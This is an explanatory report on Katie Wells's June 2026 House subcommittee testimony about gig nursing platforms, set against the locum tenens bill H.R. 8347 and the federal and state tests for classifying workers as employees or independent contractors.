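# Katie Wells's June 2026 House testimony on gig nursing platforms

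## The hearing, the witness and her argument

Gig nursing platforms are companies whose apps offer nurses and nursing assistants single shifts at hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities. Many of these workers sign on as independent contractors, whom the law treats as running their own businesses. On 9 June 2026 Katie J. Wells, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that these companies harm workers, put patients at risk, and are lobbying state legislatures to escape regulation. The subcommittee had met to discuss a bill about a different group, temporary doctors and other clinicians with advanced training. Her claims about nursing apps therefore need to be judged on both their accuracy and their relevance to that bill.

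### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Workforce Protections handles federal wage and workplace safety law for the House Committee on Education and the Workforce. Its hearing was titled "On Call for America: Strengthening Access Through Locum Tenens Providers". Locum tenens providers (Latin for "holding a place") are physicians and advanced practitioners who temporarily fill gaps at hospitals or clinics.

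Ryan Mackenzie, the Pennsylvania Republican who chairs the subcommittee, opened with rural patients. In *Opening Statement of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie (R-PA)*, Mackenzie (2026) asked listeners to imagine that the only specialist within a hundred miles changes careers or just goes on vacation. Many rural hospitals fill such gaps with locum clinicians, and Mackenzie said these clinicians deserve clear rules on their employment status. He backed H.R. 8347, the RURAL Healthcare Act, which Utah Republican Burgess Owens had introduced. The bill would classify qualifying locum clinicians as independent contractors under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), which covers minimum wage and overtime, and the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), which covers union organizing and collective bargaining.

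Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, the subcommittee's ranking member (its senior Democrat), opposed the bill. In *Workforce Protections Ranking Member Omar Opening Remarks*, Omar (2026) called it a "special carveout" for employers and warned that contractors can lose overtime pay, unemployment insurance, workers' compensation and the right to bargain collectively. She began with doctors and nurse practitioners but went on to discuss temporary nurses, who she said get the most difficult units and too little support. This was the closest either opening statement came to Wells's subject. Omar had already asked for a hearing closer to that subject. On 17 April, Omar (2026) complained that the committee had held seven hearings on artificial intelligence in that Congress and none on protections for gig workers or on misclassification, the labeling of workers as contractors when they are legally employees.

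The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *On Call for America* (2026), a web page for the hearing, lists four witnesses. Three of them came to talk about locum tenens:

- Jonathan Wolfson is a visiting fellow at the Institute for the American Worker and a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, both policy organizations. He ran the Labor Department's policy office during part of the first Trump administration. Wolfson (2026), in *Testimony of Jonathan Wolfson*, asked Congress for a "safe harbor" that would settle locum clinicians' status as contractors.
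- Autumn Begay is senior corporate counsel at CHG Healthcare, a company that places locum clinicians and so has a direct commercial interest in the bill. Begay (2026), in *Written Testimony*, urged the committee to pass it, and described it as narrow and neutral on the wider argument about gig work.
- Liya Palagashvili is a labor economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University who studies worker-classification laws. Palagashvili (2026), in *Locum Tenens, Independent Work, and Healthcare Access*, argued that strict versions of those laws can reduce the amount of work available without turning contractors into employees.

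Wells was the fourth, and the only one whose written statement gives the bill no support.

The Democrats, who were in the minority, probably chose Wells as a witness. The majority party sets the subject of a House committee hearing and picks most of the witnesses, but House rules entitle the minority to call witnesses too, and it commonly gets one on a panel of four. At this hearing, three witnesses favored contractor status for locum clinicians, while Wells made a case close to Omar's. The Democrats' web page does not record who invited each witness. In *On Call for America*, Wells (2026) thanks the chair, the ranking member and the other members for inviting her, which does not show which party chose her.

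Witnesses normally file a written statement before a House hearing and then have about five minutes to summarize it aloud. Members and their staff use the statement to prepare questions. It also goes into the hearing record, so witnesses can use it to provide footnotes and detail that don't fit in a short speech, as well as evidence that the bill's sponsors would not have looked for.

The hearing was an early step for H.R. 8347. The full committee advanced the bill on 21 July, according to *Rep. Owens’ RURAL Healthcare Act Passes Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Burgess Owens, 2026). The committee reported it to the House, with an amendment, on 2 November, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026).

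### Wells and the AI Now Institute

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017. It is now an independent institute that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and recommends policy. Wells's testimony therefore comes from an organization that usually favors more regulation. AI Now is interested in nursing apps because they use algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, track and rate work that a human manager would otherwise oversee.

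Wells is the institute's senior fellow for AI and healthcare. Her research covered ride-hailing and delivery work before it turned to gig nursing. She says she has spent fifteen years working on technology and labor, in universities and civil society groups. She wrote *Disrupting D.C.* (2023), a book on Uber's rise in Washington, with Kafui Attoh and Declan Cullen, and a report on app-based delivery work in the city with Isabella Stratta. She says she has also examined the labor conditions and political campaigns of companies including DoorDash, Grubhub and Lyft.

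In 2025 she designed a study of pricing experiments at Instacart, the grocery delivery company. Consumer Reports and the media outlet More Perfect Union made a video from it, and the company stopped the tests that December. Wells credits the study with a public apology from Instacart and with investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of New York and California. She suspects that nursing apps can offer two nurses different wages for the same work, much as Instacart could show two customers different prices for the same groceries, without either person being able to find out why.

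Her research on nursing is more recent. In December 2024, the Roosevelt Institute published *Uber for Nursing*, which she wrote with Funda Ustek Spilda, now of King's College London. The workers' accounts in the testimony come from that report. AI Now published a sequel on the platforms' lobbying in April 2026, with Maya Pinto, a specialist in employment law, as a third author. In *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, published a few weeks before the hearing, Wells (2026) introduced a broader program of work and called healthcare "ground zero" for AI companies and their products.

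That research program has since moved from gig apps to hospitals. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a composite nurse who deals with at least eight kinds of AI technology in one night shift, including a scheduling system that puts her on a shift she had asked not to work. The November report extends Wells's argument about algorithmic management, but it adds little to the June testimony about contractors because Susan's trouble is with software inside a hospital.

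### Who does what in a hospital

Distinctions between clinical jobs with similar names were central to the hearing. A "nurse" may be someone with a year of training or someone with a doctorate who puts patients under anesthesia. Details vary by state, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Job | Usual training | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing assistant | A short course (federal rules set a minimum of 75 hours for nursing homes) and a competency test | Helps patients wash, eat and move; takes basic readings such as temperature |
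| Licensed practical nurse | About a year of study and a licensing exam | Gives routine care and many medications under a registered nurse or physician |
| Registered nurse | A two- to four-year degree and a licensing exam | Assesses patients, gives medication, coordinates their care |
| Nurse practitioner | A registered nurse's license plus a master's degree or doctorate | Diagnoses and prescribes, in many states without a physician's oversight |
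| Nurse anesthetist | A registered nurse's license, critical-care experience and, for new entrants, a doctorate | Gives anesthesia and watches over the patient during it |
| Physician assistant | A master's degree, with no nursing license needed | Diagnoses, treats and prescribes, usually under an arrangement with a physician |
| Physician | Medical school and at least three years of residency | Practices medicine with full authority |

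Only some of the occupations on the list form a career path. A nursing assistant can become a registered nurse and then a nurse practitioner or nurse anesthetist, while physician assistants and physicians train by separate routes.

H.R. 8347 concerns the last four rows. Palagashvili reports federal figures for May 2024 showing median annual pay of $129,210 for nurse practitioners, $133,260 for physician assistants, $223,210 for nurse anesthetists and $239,200 or more for physicians. Wells's evidence concerns the first three rows. Her statement refers to "nurses and nursing assistants" without separating practical nurses from registered nurses. This omits useful detail, since the two differ in training, pay and what the law lets them do unsupervised.

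### The written statement in five claims

In her four-page statement, Wells says that gig nursing platforms operate in almost every state and are "reorganizing healthcare work". She then makes five claims.

1. The apps make nurses' pay uncertain and opaque. Different shifts appear on different workers' phones, and two nurses in the same hospital at the same hour can earn different amounts through the same app. Some platforms have workers bid against one another, so that the nurse who accepts the lowest rate wins the shift. Wells adds that such opacity *could* allow what the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination, the use of workers' personal data to pay them different and changing rates for the same work. She does not say that any nursing platform does this.

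2. Contractor status moves costs and risks from the company to the worker. Wells names two platforms here, ShiftKey and Clipboard Health. She says that ShiftKey and its peers provide no paid sick leave or unemployment insurance, and that workers whom a platform classifies as contractors fall outside the laws on minimum wage, overtime and workers' compensation.

3. Patients are worse off. Platforms send strangers into wards and nursing homes with little support, and the people in the beds see a new face each time. A ShiftKey nursing assistant told Wells, "You really have no one to talk to." Other workers described weak supervision, and some reported coming in sick because they had no paid leave. All of this is testimony from workers about conditions. The statement contains no figures on infections, errors, deaths or any other patient outcome.

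4. The platforms are lobbying to secure their business model in law. Wells counts seventeen states where, since 2022, lawmakers have introduced bills to treat the platforms as something distinct from healthcare staffing agencies, the older firms that supply temporary clinicians and that many states regulate. She names five companies behind the effort: CareRev, Clipboard Health, Kare Technologies, Nursa and ShiftKey. Some of the bills, in her account, would go further and exempt platforms from unemployment insurance, workers' compensation or minimum wage rules.

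5. Removing protections from healthcare workers will neither strengthen the economy nor improve care. This comes in the last paragraph as a conclusion from the other four. Wells offers no separate evidence for it, such as a comparison between states with tighter and looser rules.

The fourth claim concerns the platforms' approaches to policymakers and the legislation they want. The AI Now Institute (2026) highlighted it afterwards in its notice of the hearing. This claim is the easiest of the five to check, because bills are public documents.

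The other claims depend heavily on Wells's earlier research. Nine of the fifteen footnotes to her argument about gig nursing cite reports she co-wrote, and another cites a policy report that AI Now co-wrote. The remaining five are Dubal's law review article, one note citing two articles by other researchers on temporary nursing, and three legislative records, from Georgia, Ohio and Utah. Citing her own work is not improper, since Congress invites researchers to report their own findings and few people have studied these companies. But the testimony is only as strong as the interviews and bill searches it relies on, so a reader has to examine those.

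There is less evidence of what Wells said aloud. Citizen Portal's *House subcommittee hears competing views on HR 8347 to protect locum tenens* (2026), an AI-written summary of the session, attributes much the same points to her, including the bidding for shifts and the state bills. But it misspells the names of the other three witnesses, so its quotations deserve little trust.

Wells's written statement does not discuss or name the bill, H.R. 8347, and the words "locum tenens" appear only in the hearing's title at the top of the first page. She does not mention physicians, nurse practitioners, nurse anesthetists or physician assistants either. Her argument covers them, if at all, through two general phrases: an early warning about "the misclassification of healthcare workers, especially nurses", and a closing line about the protections of "healthcare professionals". The first phrase also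 assumes a legal conclusion. A gig nurse is misclassified only if the law treats the nurse as an employee, whatever the app's contract says, and Wells does not apply the test for employee status to any platform.

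## Employee or independent contractor: the tests and what depends on them

American law has no single definition of an employee. Congress and the states passed their wage, union, tax and insurance laws at different times, and agencies and courts apply different tests under them. A nurse can therefore be an employee under overtime law but a contractor under the law on union bargaining. The wording of the nurse's contract is a factor in most of the tests but is not decisive in any of them.

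### What an employee has and a contractor lacks

Six protections come up most often in disputes over gig work.

| Protection | What an employee gets | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | At least $7.25 an hour, and more in many states | Federal law (FLSA) and state law |
| Overtime | One and a half times regular pay after 40 hours in a week, unless the job is exempt | Federal law (FLSA); some states add to it |
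| Collective bargaining | A right to organize and bargain without retaliation | Federal law (NLRA), for private employers |
| Employer's share of payroll tax | The employer pays 7.65% of most wages toward Social Security and Medicare; a contractor pays both halves | Federal tax law |
| Unemployment insurance | Part of lost pay after a layoff, from a fund that employers pay into | State law, within a federal framework |
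| Workers' compensation | Medical care and part of lost pay after an injury at work, whoever was at fault | State law |

Laura Padin of the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-wage workers, testified to the same subcommittee under an earlier chair and added protection from harassment and discrimination to the list.

Employee status does not guarantee paid sick leave, which Wells says ShiftKey does not provide. No general federal law requires private employers to offer it, and many states don't require it either. Workers' compensation also varies by state, since Texas lets most private employers opt out.

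Misclassification also reduces revenue for the public funds that pay these benefits. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports research from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, that found social insurance programs can lose up to roughly 30 percent of the revenue they would have collected for each misclassified worker. How often companies misclassify workers is hard to estimate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Misclassification* gives a range of 10 to 30 percent of employers, but in that figure a firm that mislabels one bookkeeper counts the same as a firm that mislabels thousands of drivers.

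In return, contractors mainly get freedom over when and for whom they work. Gayed (2026), in *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back*, cites a 2023 federal survey in which 80.3 percent of independent contractors preferred their arrangement to a traditional job. The survey covered people's main jobs, so it is a poor guide to the views of nurses who pick up app shifts on top of a hospital job.

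### The economic reality test

Under the FLSA, courts ask whether a worker depends economically on a business for work or is really running their own business. The law defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", and the Supreme Court reads that phrase as covering some people who would not be employees under older legal principles.

Dependence here means relying on a company for the work itself, not needing the money. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) explained when it proposed its latest rule that a worker who has other employers, or is independently wealthy, can still be dependent in this sense. A nurse with a full-time hospital job who takes Saturday shifts through an app could be the app company's employee on Saturdays.

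Judges weigh several factors, and lists differ slightly from court to court. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the February proposal behind the new federal rule, has five:

- Control over the work. Workers who set their own schedules, choose their projects and work for competitors look like contractors. A company that controls the schedule or workload, or in practice demands exclusivity, looks like an employer. Requirements to obey the law, meet safety standards or carry insurance count for neither side.
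- Opportunity for profit or loss. This favors contractor status when workers can make or lose money through business judgment, or by investing in equipment or helpers. It favors employee status when they can earn more only by working longer or faster.
- Skill. Specialized training that the company did not provide points toward contractor status.
- Permanence. Sporadic work, or work with a fixed end date, points toward contractor status. Open-ended work points the other way.
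- Integration. Someone whose work is a component of the company's production process looks like an employee. The importance of the work to the business is a separate question and does not count here.

The Department calls control and profit or loss the "core" factors. If both point to the same classification, it sees a "substantial likelihood" that the classification is correct, and it expects the other three factors to outweigh them very rarely. Actual practice also matters more than what the contract allows. For example, a nurse's right to negotiate pay means little if no facility will negotiate.

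### The common-law test and the ABC test

In 1944 the Supreme Court held, in a case about newspaper sellers, that "employee" had a broader meaning in the NLRA than in the common law, the body of principles judges have built up over time. Congress disagreed and amended the law in 1947. Since then the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and hears complaints, has had to use common-law principles to decide who is an employee.

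The central question under the common law is who has the right to control how the worker does the job. The Board also considers factors such as who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts, whether the company pays by time or by the job, and whether the worker has a distinct business. Board members have disagreed about how much weight to give a worker's chance to act as an entrepreneur. The Board gave it more weight in a 2019 case about airport shuttle drivers, then reduced that weight in a 2023 case about an opera company's stylists. The FLSA defines "employee" more broadly than the common law does, so a gig nurse could have a right to overtime without a right to bargain.

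The ABC test is harder on companies because it starts from a presumption that the worker is an employee. To rebut that, the company generally has to prove all three of these:

- A: the worker is free from its control;
- B: the work is outside the usual course of its business (some states also accept work done away from its premises);
- C: the worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

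California, Massachusetts and New Jersey apply versions of the test to wage claims, and many more states use all or part of it for unemployment insurance. New Jersey's labor department adopted a detailed rule on the test in May 2026. *New Jersey Employers Should Prepare Now for Oct. 1 Independent Contractor Rule* (O'Malley, Futterman and colleagues, 2026) advised companies to get ready for it. Law360's *Calif. Has Over 100 ABC Test Carveouts; NJ's Rule Has None* contrasts that rule with California's long list of exemptions. California exempts physicians, whose status depends on an older multi-factor test, but not nurses.

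A nursing platform would have the most trouble with Part B. It could argue that its business is software and that nursing is the hospitals' business. Uber and Lyft made a similar argument about driving, but it did not persuade a California appeals court in 2020. Arrangements that few people would call abusive can also fail Part B. According to Legis1, Elaine Buxton, who runs a customer-research firm, told the House Small Business Committee in April 2026 that Part B set an impossible standard for companies like hers.

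### The Labor Department's changing rule

The economic reality factors are decades old, but the Labor Department has repeatedly changed how it weighs them. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, it published a rule built on the two core factors. The Biden administration replaced that rule with the department's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024), which took effect on 11 March 2024.

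The 2024 rule has six factors and gives none of them a fixed weight. It differs from the 2021 approach in two ways that matter for nursing apps. Investigators were to ask whether the work was integral to the company's business, meaning critical or central to it, and to compare the worker's investment with the company's. Both factors would favor employee status if an app company has spent heavily on software and sells little except nurses' shifts.

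Gayed counts five lawsuits against the 2024 rule. On 1 May 2025 the Department, again under President Trump, told its staff to stop applying the rule in investigations. The law firm Taft's *Agency Update* describes this as a return to the earlier multi-factor test until further notice. The 2024 rule stayed in force for private lawsuits.

The Department proposed a replacement for the 2024 rule in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Expand Gig Worker Status Rules* (2026) reported that the proposal would make it easier for gig companies to classify workers as contractors. The Department had received more than 16,000 comments by the 28 April deadline, six weeks before Wells testified. It announced the final rule on 19 November, to take effect on 22 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the 2024 rule is still in the federal regulations, but the Department is not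 applying it, and its replacement is not yet in force.

According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the final version keeps the two core factors and adds examples, including some about digital platform workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the main business lobby, welcomed it and expects employers to hire contractors "with confidence". Lawyers at the firm Michael Best warn in WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) that the rule is not a safe harbor for every contractor relationship and that later administrations may change it again.

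The rule covers only the FLSA, the federal family leave law and a law on farm workers. It doesn't change the NLRA, the tax code or any state law, so it doesn't affect unemployment insurance or workers' compensation. Judges can also interpret the FLSA for themselves. But the rule could still cost a nurse back pay, because an employer that relied on it in good faith can raise that as a defense, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

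### A nursing assistant and an anesthesiologist

Suppose a nursing assistant takes single shifts at nursing homes through an app, at whatever hourly rate the app shows, and an anesthesiologist signs up through an agency for three months at a rural hospital, at a daily rate she negotiated. The five factors apply to these two workers roughly as follows.

| Factor | Nursing assistant | Anesthesiologist |
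|---|---|---|
| Control | Mixed. Chooses shifts and can use rival apps, but the nursing home directs the work | Mixed. Makes the clinical decisions, but the hospital sets the schedule |
| Profit or loss | Employee. Earns more mainly by working more hours | Unclear. Bargains over the rate, but earns by the day and invests little |
| Skill | Leans employee. A short course is enough | Contractor. Brings years of training to the job |
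| Permanence | Mixed. Each shift stands alone, but the arrangement can run for years | Contractor. The assignment has an end date |
| Integration | Employee. Cares for the same residents as the staff assistants | Employee. Works in the hospital's operating rooms with its staff |

On these facts, the nursing assistant is probably an employee. The anesthesiologist could be either, but is somewhat more likely to be a contractor. The two workers differ most clearly on skill and permanence, which are not core factors.

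Control distinguishes the nursing assistant from the anesthesiologist less than one might expect. The assistant can decide on Tuesday not to work on Wednesday, while the anesthesiologist is committed for three months. Platforms can build a serious case for contractor status on that freedom. *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work* (Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk, 2026) argues that the Department's emphasis on initiative makes workers' discretion more relevant in app-based work. The exemption for legal and safety requirements also helps platforms, since much of the control in healthcare comes from such requirements, from license checks to infection rules.

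The profit-or-loss factor is harder for the platforms to argue. In the February proposal's example of a home-repair worker who gets jobs through an app, this factor favors contractor status, but that worker can raise his earnings meaningfully through business sense and by investing in his own equipment. A nursing assistant uses some judgment in holding out for better-paid shifts, but accepting a lower rate to beat another bidder involves little business strategy. If the app cuts off people who cancel too often, the control factor also starts to shift toward employee status.

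The anesthesiologist's classification is uncertain enough to explain why Wolfson wants Congress to write a safe harbor. A hospital that schedules a doctor for three months and pays her by the day can't be sure whether a judge would consider her an employee or an independent contractor.

She has much less money at stake, though, because physicians who practice medicine are exempt from the FLSA's minimum wage and overtime rules even when they are employees. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in 2014, in a pathologist's case against a South Dakota hospital. It declined to use the economic reality test for his family leave claim, partly because his professional work was exempt from the FLSA's standards. The Labor Department thinks the court was wrong about that.

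Employee status would give the nursing assistant minimum wage and overtime rights, as it would a practical nurse or a registered nurse on hourly pay. In *Belt v. EmCare* (2006), the Fifth Circuit held that nurse practitioners and physician assistants can also claim overtime if their employer pays them by the hour instead of a salary. Employee status would therefore give overtime rights to some of the advanced practitioners in H.R. 8347, but not to the doctors.

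The app company, the nursing home or both could qualify as the employer, and a court would have to look at each relationship. Say the nursing assistant works 24 hours in a week at each of two unrelated nursing homes. If the app company is her employer, she has worked 48 hours for it and is due eight hours of overtime. She is due no overtime if each home is her only employer for the shifts she works there.

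### What courts have decided about nurses

The closest precedent is the Labor Department's case against Medical Staffing of America, a Virginia company that traded as Steadfast Medical Staffing. The company supplied registered nurses, practical nurses and nursing assistants to healthcare facilities and treated them as contractors. In January 2022, after a trial, a federal judge in Norfolk ruled that about 1,100 of these workers were employees and were owed overtime. The Fourth Circuit upheld the decision in 2025, by which time the company owed more than $9 million in back pay and damages.

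Steadfast's nurses could turn down shifts and work elsewhere, as app nurses can. The courts gave more weight to the company's control over pay and working conditions, and to the fact that nurses could earn more only by working more. They applied the Fourth Circuit's own six-factor test, so the new federal rule does not undo the precedent.

The Second Circuit had reached the same result in *Brock v. Superior Care* (1988), holding that nurses whom a staffing firm sent to patients' homes and to institutions were its employees. The judges thought the firm could control the nurses even though its supervisors visited only once or twice a month. They gave little weight to the nurses' skill, because the nurses didn't use it to run businesses, or to their frequent moves between assignments, because temporary nursing works that way. A nursing platform that cited its short shifts as evidence of independence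 would have to address that reasoning.

Staffing firms have won under other laws. In *Hospital Resource Personnel v. United States* (1995), the Eleventh Circuit sided with a firm that had not paid employment taxes for the critical-care nurses it supplied. Federal tax law protects companies that had a reasonable basis for treating workers as contractors, and the court found that this firm did.

None of these firms ran a modern gig app. *Steadfast* and *Superior Care* give app nurses a strong argument that they are employees under the FLSA, especially in the states those courts cover. The rulings don't establish that nurses on ShiftKey or Clipboard Health are employees, because a judge would have to examine those platforms' working arrangements separately.

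### Excluded in law or in practice

Wells's claim that platform contractors "are excluded" from minimum wage, overtime and workers' compensation laws is too strong as a statement of law. If a nursing assistant meets the test for an employee, she has had the right to overtime all along, and the company has been breaking the law by not paying it. The laws exclude her only if she doesn't meet the test, in which case she isn't misclassified. Padin similarly conflates misclassification with legal exclusion when she testifies that misclassification "excludes workers" from basic rights.

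Wells's phrase is more accurate as a description of working life. The company doesn't pay overtime, withhold tax or contribute to the unemployment fund, and this continues until somebody challenges it. The worker also has to pursue different rights through different bodies. She can claim unemployment benefits or workers' compensation from a state agency, which will decide her status as part of the claim. She can pursue union rights through the National Labor Relations Board. For unpaid wages, she can complain to the Labor Department or sue, normally within two years, or three if the violation was willful.

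Gig companies commonly put an arbitration clause in the terms that workers accept when they sign up. The worker agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and usually to bring them alone. The Supreme Court upheld such waivers of group claims for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). A nursing assistant may be owed only a few hundred dollars in overtime, and few lawyers will pursue that for one client, though they might if a thousand workers could sue together. Arbitration is also mostly private, so a nurse's win sets no precedent for others. Workers have sometimes responded by filing thousands of individual claims at once, as DoorDash couriers did, but they need a law firm willing to organize the claims.

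An arbitration clause does not bind government agencies, which never signed it. The Labor Department can still sue on behalf of a whole workforce, as it did in both *Steadfast* and *Superior Care*. Nurses who have signed away group claims therefore depend heavily on which cases the Department chooses to bring. From 22 January 2027, its investigators will make that choice under the two-core-factor rule.

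## The bill on temporary doctors and the case for it

The Labor Department has rewritten its test for who is a contractor three times since January 2021, and a later administration could rewrite it again. H.R. 8347 would set the status of temporary doctors and advanced practitioners by statute, so no agency could change it and judges would no longer weigh the economic reality of each assignment.

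American locum tenens work began in Utah in the 1970s, when the Health Systems Research Institute in Salt Lake City recruited doctors to cover rural practices while the regular doctors took courses or went on vacation. The industry still has a base there. Burgess Owens, who introduced the bill, represents a Utah district. The Office of Rep. Burgess Owens' *Rep. Owens Introduces RURAL Healthcare Act to Secure Healthcare Staffing* (2026) includes endorsements from two staffing companies, CHG Healthcare and Fusion Healthcare Staffing, both headquartered in the suburbs of Salt Lake City.

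### What the text would do

Owens introduced the *Reinforcing Underserved, Rural, and Local Healthcare Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 16 April 2026. Under its main provision, which is one sentence long, a qualifying clinician "shall not be considered an employee" of "the entity on behalf of which" he or she provides temporary services. Most of the remaining text defines who qualifies.

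The sentence applies to two laws, the FLSA and the NLRA. For doctors, the FLSA part would change little, because they have no right to minimum wage or overtime even as employees. But they could lose smaller FLSA rights, including breaks to pump breast milk (Sanders, Shierholz and Wilson, 2026, *EPI comment on DOL's proposed rule*) and equal pay for men and women.

Advanced practitioners have more at stake because those on hourly pay can claim overtime. Suppose a nurse practitioner works five 12-hour shifts a week for 13 weeks at $90 an hour. If she is an employee, she earns an extra $45 for each of the 20 hours beyond 40 each week, or $11,700 over the assignment. Under the bill she could not claim that money from the hospital.

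The NLRA protects employees whether or not they have a union. For example, a covered employer can't fire two physician assistants for complaining together about unsafe staffing. Contractors have no such protection. This part of the bill would make no difference at county and other public hospitals, including many rural ones, because the NLRA doesn't apply to them.

The bill covers nurse practitioners, physician assistants, nurse anesthetists and physicians. Its definition of "physician" is broad because it comes from two other federal laws. Medicare law counts dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and, for limited purposes, chiropractors as physicians. The law on injured federal workers adds clinical psychologists. The bill does not cover pharmacists, although Wolfson (2026), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Education and the Workforce*, asked Congress to protect them too.

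The bill covers temporary work "whether or not provided as a substitute for another provider", including work to give a hospital "scheduling flexibility". It sets no minimum length, so a single shift would qualify, and the maximum is one continuous year at a single site.

The bill's one-year limit is loose because the bill doesn't define "continuous" or set a minimum break before a new one-year period can start. Begay describes a Chicago cardiologist who spends two weeks of every month at a rural hospital in South Dakota. If the two weeks away interrupt the year, the cardiologist could work there as a contractor for a decade. If they don't, the bill's protection would end after twelve months and the ordinary tests would apply again.

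Finally, the clinician must have a written contract saying that he or she will not be treated as an employee. Such wording carries little weight under the ordinary tests for employee status. Under the bill it would decide the matter, no matter who set the hours or the pay, provided that the clinician's occupation and length of stay qualified. Omar is therefore right that the bill is a blanket rule that would apply "regardless of the realities of their working relationship". Begay calls the bill narrow, which is true only of the laws and occupations it covers.

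Wolfson thinks a safe harbor should rest on the worker's choice, but the bill doesn't ensure that workers have one. A hospital could offer only contractor terms. An anesthesiologist with five other offers can easily turn those terms down, but a newly qualified physician assistant with one hospital nearby may not be able to.

### The hospital, the staffing firm or both

In a locum assignment, the hospital usually pays a staffing agency, which recruits and pays the clinician. It is not clear whether "the entity on behalf of which" the clinician works means the hospital alone or the agency as well.

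Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, introduced two other bills that are clearer on this point. The *Health Care Provider Shortage Minimization Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) deals with tax. The *Rural and Underserved Health Care Staffing Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which came two months before Owens's bill, deals with employment law.

| Bill | Federal laws affected | Who would not be the employer |
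|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8347 (Owens, April 2026) | FLSA and NLRA | "The entity on behalf of which" the clinician provides services |
| H.R. 7686 (Carter, February 2026) | FLSA, NLRA, and laws on discrimination, disability, family leave, benefit plans and public health | The entity on behalf of which the clinician works, "including any contracting agency or payor" |
| H.R. 1160 (Carter, February 2025) | Tax code | The client, any agency that contracts with the clinician, and any payor |

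An agency could argue that Owens's phrase covers it too. Carter's word "including" suggests that an agency is one kind of entity on whose behalf a clinician works. An agency that has promised a hospital a month of emergency cover also needs the doctor to fulfill that promise. The heading of Owens's bill refers to classifying these clinicians "as independent contractors" and doesn't limit that to one relationship.

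The case against reading the bill to cover the agency is at least as good. In ordinary speech, a doctor treats patients on behalf of the hospital, not the agency that placed her there. The phrase is also singular. Finally, Carter had already written language that named the agency, and Owens's bill omits it, though this may carry little weight because courts don't usually read much into differences between bills that never became law. The hospital is clearly covered, but a court could rule either way on the agency.

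If the bill protects only hospitals, it leaves a serious gap for the staffing industry. The nurse practitioner with the $11,700 claim could still bring it against the agency, and in both *Steadfast* and *Superior Care* the courts found that the staffing firm was the nurses' employer. Begay told the committee that the bill would give certainty to staffing agencies as well as hospitals, but her own company would get that certainty only if the bill is read to protect agencies too.

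### What the bill leaves alone

The bill has no rural requirement. The word "rural" appears only in the title, and the bill would treat a hospital in Manhattan the same as one in the Grand Canyon. Wolfson cites an estimate that rural communities accounted for 27 percent of locum assignments in 2025. If that is right, most of the assignments the bill protects would be outside rural communities.

The bill doesn't change tax law either. Wolfson warns that hospitals would have to withhold payroll taxes if locum doctors became employees, but the tax code determines who is subject to withholding, so he also wants Congress to pass H.R. 1160.

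H.R. 8347 would also leave state law unchanged, which is awkward for its supporters because their best examples of harm come from state rules. Begay says California's ABC test led some advanced practitioners to refuse assignments there and some agencies to stop placing them. She also objects to the quarterly reports New York requires from locum agencies, which have columns for "regular pay" and "overtime".

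Omar's list of lost protections has the same weakness. The bill concerns only overtime and bargaining. The states decide who gets unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, and they could continue to cover locum clinicians.

The bill leaves out registered nurses, practical nurses and nursing assistants, who make up nearly all the workers on gig nursing platforms.

### Shortages and empty posts

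Wolfson starts his argument with a shortage of doctors. He cites a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that the country could be short of as many as 86,000 doctors by 2036, the top of a range that begins at 13,500. Owens's office uses a higher figure of 139,000 by 2033, which matches the top of the range in the association's 2020 projections.

The rural shortage already exists, so it is easier to establish. About 20 percent of Americans live in rural areas, according to Wolfson, but only 9 percent of physicians practice there. Palagashvili found a similar gap in census data, with 134 physicians for every 100,000 residents outside metropolitan areas and 347 inside them. The gap for advanced practitioners is much smaller, with 125 outside metropolitan areas and 159 inside.

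Doctors' posts also take a long time to fill. Mackenzie put the average at 189 days for a primary care job and 226 for a specialist one, though he cited no source in his opening statement. Wolfson argues that while a post is empty, a hospital is often choosing between a locum doctor and no doctor.

Omar accepts that rural areas are short of clinicians but wants a different remedy. She blames Congress for part of the problem because it cut nearly $1 trillion from Medicaid and restricted student loans in H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law. She proposes targeted investment, training, workforce development and help with repaying student loans instead. She didn't say how much any of these would cost or how many clinicians they would bring.

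Wolfson estimates that new residency places would take seven to ten years to make a noticeable difference to patients. Loan repayment can work faster because it attracts people who have already qualified. The National Health Service Corps, a federal program, pays off part of clinicians' debts if they work in shortage areas. But it can't fill a shift at a few days' notice, as a locum agency sometimes can. Congress could also adopt Omar's proposals and still pass the bill, so they don't really answer Wolfson's point about temporary cover.

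Wolfson's case is weaker where it links shortages to legal status. A locum doctor employed by an agency could cover the same shift as one working as a contractor. Wolfson says that hospitals worried about a future ruling will often cancel the contract or leave the shift empty, but he does not name a hospital that has done so. As the legal uncertainty he describes grew, the number of locum doctors more than doubled, from 26,325 in 2015 to 55,872 in 2024, according to CHG figures he cites.

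He answers that a future administration could bring back a stricter rule, and that the PRO Act, a Democratic bill, would write the ABC test into the NLRA. Locum doctors would struggle with Part B of that test because they provide medical care for businesses that also provide it. This is a fair reason to want a statute, but it concerns a risk rather than a loss that has already happened.

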